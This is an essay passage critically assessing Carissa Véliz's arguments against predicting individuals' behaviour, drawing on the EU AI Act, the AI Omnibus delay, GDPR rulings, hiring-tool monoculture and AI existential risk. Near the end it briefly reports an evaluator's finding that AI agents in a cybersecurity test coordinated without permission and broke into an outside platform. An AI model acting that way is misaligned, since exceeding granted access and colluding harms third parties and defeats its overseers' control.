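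Others think the Act costs European companies too much. Raue, von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights*, report fears that red tape will burden small firms and start-ups. The Act also arrived alongside many other EU laws on digital competition, online safety and cybersecurity (Meyers 2025, *Better Regulation and the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act*). In its 2021 proposal, the Commission estimated that compliance would cost a provider €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification might add €3,000 to €7,500. Together these costs are 5% to 9% of the system's value, which a large company could absorb more easily than a start-up with one product.

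Interviewed by del Castillo (2026) in *Esta filósofa ha estudiado a los "profetas" de la IA*, Véliz said that trying to make products more ethical does not slow down technology. Before a talk at TEDxPorto in March 2025, she also argued against treating the geopolitics of AI as a race. These arguments address the claim that Europe should deregulate to catch up with the United States or China, but not the narrower complaint that the same protection could cost less. Her own proposal would raise costs further, because a randomised trial and an agency's approval would cost far more than the Act's self-assessment, and the companies best able to pay would be the large ones whose power she wants to reduce.

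### The AI Omnibus

The EU has since given companies more time to comply. The AI Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to begin. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the Omnibus postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and the later one to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

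The delay gives developers of hiring software another sixteen months before they must carry out the tests that the Act requires. The GDPR and anti-discrimination law still protect job applicants, but they do not require developers to test the software before selling it. The delay also applies to the Act's safeguards for facial recognition on recorded footage, which are among the duties for high-risk systems. Some of the effects will last beyond 2027, because systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their developers change the design significantly, and a later start exempts more of them.

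The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which use AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and, according to the European Commission, began to apply on 2 December 2026. It targets what people make with AI, whereas Véliz's main proposals target the sale of the data that goes into it. A ban on trading personal data would hardly affect these apps, since a user can upload a photograph of a classmate.

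Véliz does not seem to have reacted to the AI Omnibus. The delay conflicts with her 2021 demand that companies test algorithms before using them on the public, but she has never endorsed the particular tests the EU postponed.

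## Her call for limits on predictions about individuals

In *Prophecy*, Véliz objects to predicting how individuals will behave. A hiring program could choose applicants this way even if it met every requirement of the AI Act and used only data they had agreed to share. Ethics Unwrapped quotes a passage in which she calls prediction digital technology's "other great sin", after the invasion of privacy, and adds that companies would be less interested in surveillance if they weren't trying to predict people's lives. She had already raised this concern in 2021, when *If AI Is Predicting Your Future, Are You Still Free?* described algorithms that infer whether people will change jobs, fall ill or commit a crime. In 2026 she began to call for rules on such predictions.

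### Why she treats people differently from the weather

The programs behind chatbots and hiring software learn patterns from past records and use them to predict something unknown, such as the next word of a sentence or an applicant's future performance. Véliz concludes in *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common* that AI can at best project past data forward, because there are no records of the future.

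In *AI is the new Oracle of Delphi. That’s bad news*, Véliz (2026) argues that a forecast about a person, unlike a forecast of rain, can help to bring about what it predicts. She gives the example of software that predicts a bleak financial future for someone. Lenders then refuse that person credit, which makes them poorer.

McBrien, Véliz and Patja (2026), in *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz*, discuss the philosopher J. L. Austin's observation that some sentences perform actions instead of describing them. For example, an official who marries two people changes their legal status by speaking. Véliz thinks that many predictions are disguised commands, so that "it will rain" means "take your umbrella". Her view fits a technology executive's announcement that everyone will soon use AI. It fits a credit score less well, because the borrower may never see it, although one could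 say that the bank treats it as a command.

Véliz uses "prediction" for all of these, which sometimes weakens her argument. In the passage from *Prophecy*, she says that AI would not tend to fabricate information if we did not use it to make predictions about people. But chatbots fabricate information because they predict plausible words, and they would still fabricate it if nobody used AI to score borrowers. A law on credit forecasts would not have to cover chatbots.

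Véliz accepts predictions about populations, which she considers important for public health and supply chains. But she says nobody should use predictions about individuals to refuse them a job or a grant, much less to decide how a court treats them. She also approves of using AI to search for new antibiotics, because scientists then test the promising molecules in a laboratory.

Véliz has two reasons for limiting predictions about individuals besides the problem of self-fulfilling predictions. An accused person can dispute clear criteria and evidence but cannot argue against a statistical guess about their future. Using predictions also means judging people by what an algorithm predicts they will do, before they have done anything to deserve it.

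Véliz cites a legal precedent from ancient Rome, where, she writes, the authorities at various times banned prophecies about the emperor's death because they tended to lead to his murder. In the conversation with Green, she said the ban covered prophecies about anybody's death. The historian Cassius Dio reports that in AD 11 Augustus issued an edict forbidding diviners to prophesy about death, even in front of witnesses. The precedent shows that a state can treat a prediction as a dangerous act. But the emperors were protecting their own power, whereas Véliz wants to protect job applicants and defendants from institutions stronger than they are. A modern law could also allow forecasts and restrict only their use.

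### The applicant whom every employer rejects

Véliz's main example is a job applicant whom a program rates as unemployable. Other employers use much the same software, so they reject her too. She stays out of work, and the company can then cite her unemployment as proof that the program was right.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people each apply to the same five employers, and 800 of them would do the job well. All five employers use the same screening tool, which rejects 200 people, including 120 who would do the job well. A year later, everyone the tool accepted has a job and all 200 people it rejected are unemployed. The vendor reports that its negative predictions were 100% accurate. Only 80 of the 200 rejections (40%) were correct, but nobody can find this out because the other 120 people never got the chance to work.

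If each employer instead uses a different tool, equally bad but with mistakes unrelated to those of the others, each tool still rejects 15% of the good workers. But the chance that all five reject the same good worker is 0.15 to the fifth power, or less than one in 10,000, so almost every good worker gets an offer from at least one employer.

Real tools fall somewhere between these two cases. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models on two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four answers to choose from, unrelated mistakes would match about a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Employers who buy from competing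 vendors may therefore still turn away the same people, although the 60% figure comes from test questions, not hiring.

Sharing a tool also has some advantages. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2024) analysed a mathematical model of a job market. Employers who shared an algorithm generally hired less suitable people, but more applicants got their first choice, because those the algorithm rated highly received offers everywhere and could choose among them. Sharing the algorithm harmed applicants it rated poorly.

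Complete exclusion is probably rare, since many people find work through personal contacts. Véliz told Green about a man whom employers reject whenever he applies through normal channels, but who gets excellent offers from senior people at technology companies. Her guess, which is plausible, is that the software cannot handle his unusual CV. An equally unusual applicant without his contacts would not have this other way to find work.

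### What EU law already says about predictions

In her *Economist* article, Véliz also complains that people may act on forecasts about others without even notifying them. The GDPR, like the AI Act, limits this. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone, if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement.

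There are three exceptions. A company may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the result. It must also tell the person that it uses automated decisions and give meaningful information about the logic behind them.

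A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The European Court of Justice made a similar tactic harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA could deny having made a decision.

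In February 2025, the Court added to this in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, whose assessment had led a phone company to refuse a customer a contract costing €10 a month. It ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. If the agency claims a trade secret, an authority or court must weigh that claim against the customer's right to an explanation.

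By the same reasoning, a vendor whose scores largely decide who gets an interview might be making decisions under Article 22. But the Court didn't say how much an employer must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply. If software ranks 300 applicants and a recruiter chooses among the top 30 without reading the other applications, the software alone seems to have rejected the other 270.

The AI Act adds rules for particular kinds of prediction.

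| Prediction | The AI Act's rule | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Someone will commit a crime | Bans AI forecasts that rest only on profiling or personality traits | Forecasts that also use facts about the person's conduct, which are high-risk; forecasts about neighbourhoods |
| An applicant will do well in a job | High-risk | Employers may still reject people because of the forecast |
| A borrower will repay | High-risk, except for systems that detect fraud | Lenders may still refuse people because of the forecast |
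| A customer will fall ill or die early | High-risk when used to price health or life insurance | Insurers may still charge for individual risk where national law allows it |

The ban on crime prediction comes closest to what Véliz wants, because it applies no matter how carefully the developer has tested the forecast. But the word "only" makes the ban narrow. Véliz opposes any use of algorithms in bail and sentencing, whereas the Act would allow a reoffending score that is also based on what the defendant has done. For the high-risk systems in the table, the Act will require organisations to tell people that AI helped make a decision about them, but the AI Omnibus postponed this duty, along with others.

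People can also claim compensation under the GDPR and sue under anti-discrimination law. Even in the United States, where the rules are weaker, a federal judge in California allowed older applicants in May 2025 to pursue a collective claim against Workday, whose screening software many employers use. But to bring a claim, an applicant has to know or suspect that software rejected her, and she rarely has the evidence.

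Véliz's complaint is stronger in a narrower form. Apart from the ban on crime prediction, EU law mostly regulates how organisations make and use forecasts, and seldom requires that a forecast be a fair reason to refuse someone. It also applies to each system or decision separately, so no rule covers a case where five employers each follow the law but all reject the same 120 good workers. The proposed GDPR amendments would move the law further from her position by letting a company automate a decision that is necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

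### Human judges and doctors also predict

The obvious objection is that people also make predictions, often badly. A judge who rules on bail must estimate whether the defendant will flee or commit another crime, with or without software. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on New York City arrest records and simulated using it in place of judges. The algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 25% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 42% fewer people without increasing crime. The researchers had no record of what jailed defendants would have done if released, the same gap as in hiring. They addressed this gap by comparing strict judges with lenient ones, which makes the result credible but not certain.

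Véliz herself gave evidence for this objection when she told Privacy Guides about a study suggesting that judges give harsher sentences when hungry. Other researchers have disputed that finding, but if it is correct, it is a reason to want less human discretion.

She also praises the British students who protested in 2020, when the government used an algorithm to predict the grades they would have got in exams cancelled because of the pandemic. The government gave in and awarded the grades that teachers had estimated, which were also predictions. It was reasonable for the students to prefer predictions by people who knew them, but this doesn't show that institutions can do without predictions.

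Her best reply is that decisions should follow criteria that people can see and contest. An applicant who lacks a required licence knows why she failed and can get one. A lender could likewise publish a limit on how much debt a borrower may have relative to income. Such a limit is still a crude prediction of who will repay, and it would wrongly exclude some people a better model would accept. Véliz would have to argue that a rule borrowers can understand and challenge is worth those extra mistakes.

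Medicine is a harder case for her position, because a doctor who estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack is predicting something about an individual in the hope of preventing it. Véliz told Privacy Guides that predictive algorithms are narrowing people's freedom in the doctor's office as well as in courts and hiring, and she has not set out an exception for screening. She could base one on the purpose of the forecast. A high screening score usually leads to the offer of a further test, which the patient can decline and which may show that the score was wrong. An insurer who uses the same score to raise the patient's premium gives the patient no chance to refuse or to show that the score was wrong.

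The distinction between predictions about populations and predictions about individuals weakens when care is scarce. Deciding by group average is less intrusive than deciding by individual risk, but it isn't always better for the individual. A forum post, Privacy Guides Community's *Beware the Power of Prediction* (2026), objects that predictions about populations can discriminate too, and gives the hypothetical example of a health service that encourages mammograms only after the age of 45. A woman of 21 who wants one might then have trouble getting it, although nobody made a prediction about her.

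Véliz argues that individual forecasts defeat the purpose of insurance, which is for lucky people to pay for unlucky ones when nobody knows who will be which. Her example in the same interview is a health plan at Harvard. After the university began paying the same amount towards every plan, mainly sicker employees chose the generous one, and its price rose until the plan disappeared. This shows how risk sharing can collapse, but a ban on forecasts by insurers would not have saved the plan, because the employees predicted their own health without an algorithm.

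### Accuracy and fairness

Véliz also doubts that AI can predict social events well. She says that predictions are at best educated guesses, and that experts are no better than anyone else at foreseeing where their own field is going. AI's recent results in forecasting contests count against a general version of this doubt. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. The contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (December 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring 2026 round, but a year before that round the professionals had led by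 20 points.

These contests cover public events, and a forecaster who does well at them may still predict one person's life poorly. In an older test, reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues gave 160 teams detailed records on thousands of American families and asked them to predict outcomes such as eviction and school grades. The best entries were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables. Current AI might do better, but it cannot use facts that nobody recorded.

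Even if forecasts were excellent, using them could still be unfair. Suppose a program gives each of 100 borrowers a 30% chance of default, and 30 of them would default. The program is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its percentages match what happens, but a bank that refuses all 100 turns away 70 people who would have repaid. With a more precise program, the bank would turn away fewer of them, though it might still refuse a borrower because of her family history or neighbourhood, which she did nothing to deserve. The contests also score forecasters on events they usually don't influence, whereas a bank can make its own forecast come true, so its good record may partly reflect harm it has caused.

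Ignoring accurate forecasts would also be unfair to some people. If banks lend to more people who default, other customers pay higher interest, and if judges release more defendants who are dangerous, more people become victims of crime. Véliz's argument is strongest where a mistake would greatly harm the person being judged and accepting the risk would do little harm to others, as with a first job or a small grant.

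### Why she distrusts existential risk

Véliz is also suspicious of predictions that AI will wipe out humanity. She told Green that existential risk is "extremely speculative" and that people use it as a trump card to justify dangerous policies, such as total surveillance. She did not name any philosopher who makes this argument, but the best-known version is Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom argued that if technology let small groups cause mass destruction, preventing it might require extremely intrusive policing. His argument was conditional and he discussed the danger of tyranny, so Véliz's criticism applies best to people who treat his scenario as a plan.

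She makes a similar objection to longtermism, the view that we should give heavy weight to the interests of future generations. She argues that if trillions of people may live in the future, almost any harm to people alive today can look negligible by comparison. This is a good reason not to base policy on one enormous number. It doesn't show that the danger of extinction is small, and someone who cares only about people alive today would also want to prevent it.

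In September 2026, warnings of this kind were widely reported. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, responded to Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, who had said that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus rejected that scenario but thought Coxon could testify to what people at those companies believe. Days later, Véliz (2026), in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, advised readers to ask who was making such a prediction, what evidence supported it and who stood to gain. She wrote that she wanted to stop technologies that "surveil and predict", but not to stop or even slow down AI. She sees the danger in the people and companies that make and use AI. Dave Troy Presents' *The Power of Predictions with Carissa Véliz* summarises her as saying that warnings about killer robots distract from AI's usefulness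 to authoritarians.

It is sensible to ask who profits from a warning when an executive is selling shares, but the answer does little to show whether the warning is true. A company may exaggerate a real danger, and some people who issue warnings have nothing to sell. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) call for governments to require incident reports, protect whistleblowers and inspect the most powerful models, with the power to halt development if necessary. None of these measures involves watching the general public. The evidence also now includes more than forecasts. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August 2026 that OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test had coordinated without permission and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lawmakers can respond to this incident, which was far less serious than extinction,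 without accepting anyone's forecast for 2030. Véliz could support many of the proposed rules, since they hold companies responsible for what their systems do.

Her belief that AI smarter than humans is "very far away" has held up less well. In April 2026 she told Privacy Guides that large language models "can't do math", and in the podcast with Green, published in May, she compared fear of AI smarter than humans to fear of a calculator. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, appeared in November 2026, made with the help of AI. In December, Anthropic's model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026).

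Véliz can still say, as she did to Green, that intelligence is much wider than calculation and that language models make mistakes no human would make. Terence Tao and other Fields Medal winners drew a related distinction in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), accepting that AI can solve major problems but holding that the real goal of mathematics is understanding. Still, these results make "very far away" a weak basis for policy. That claim is also a prediction about the future of a field, and Véliz herself says expertise doesn't make such predictions more reliable.
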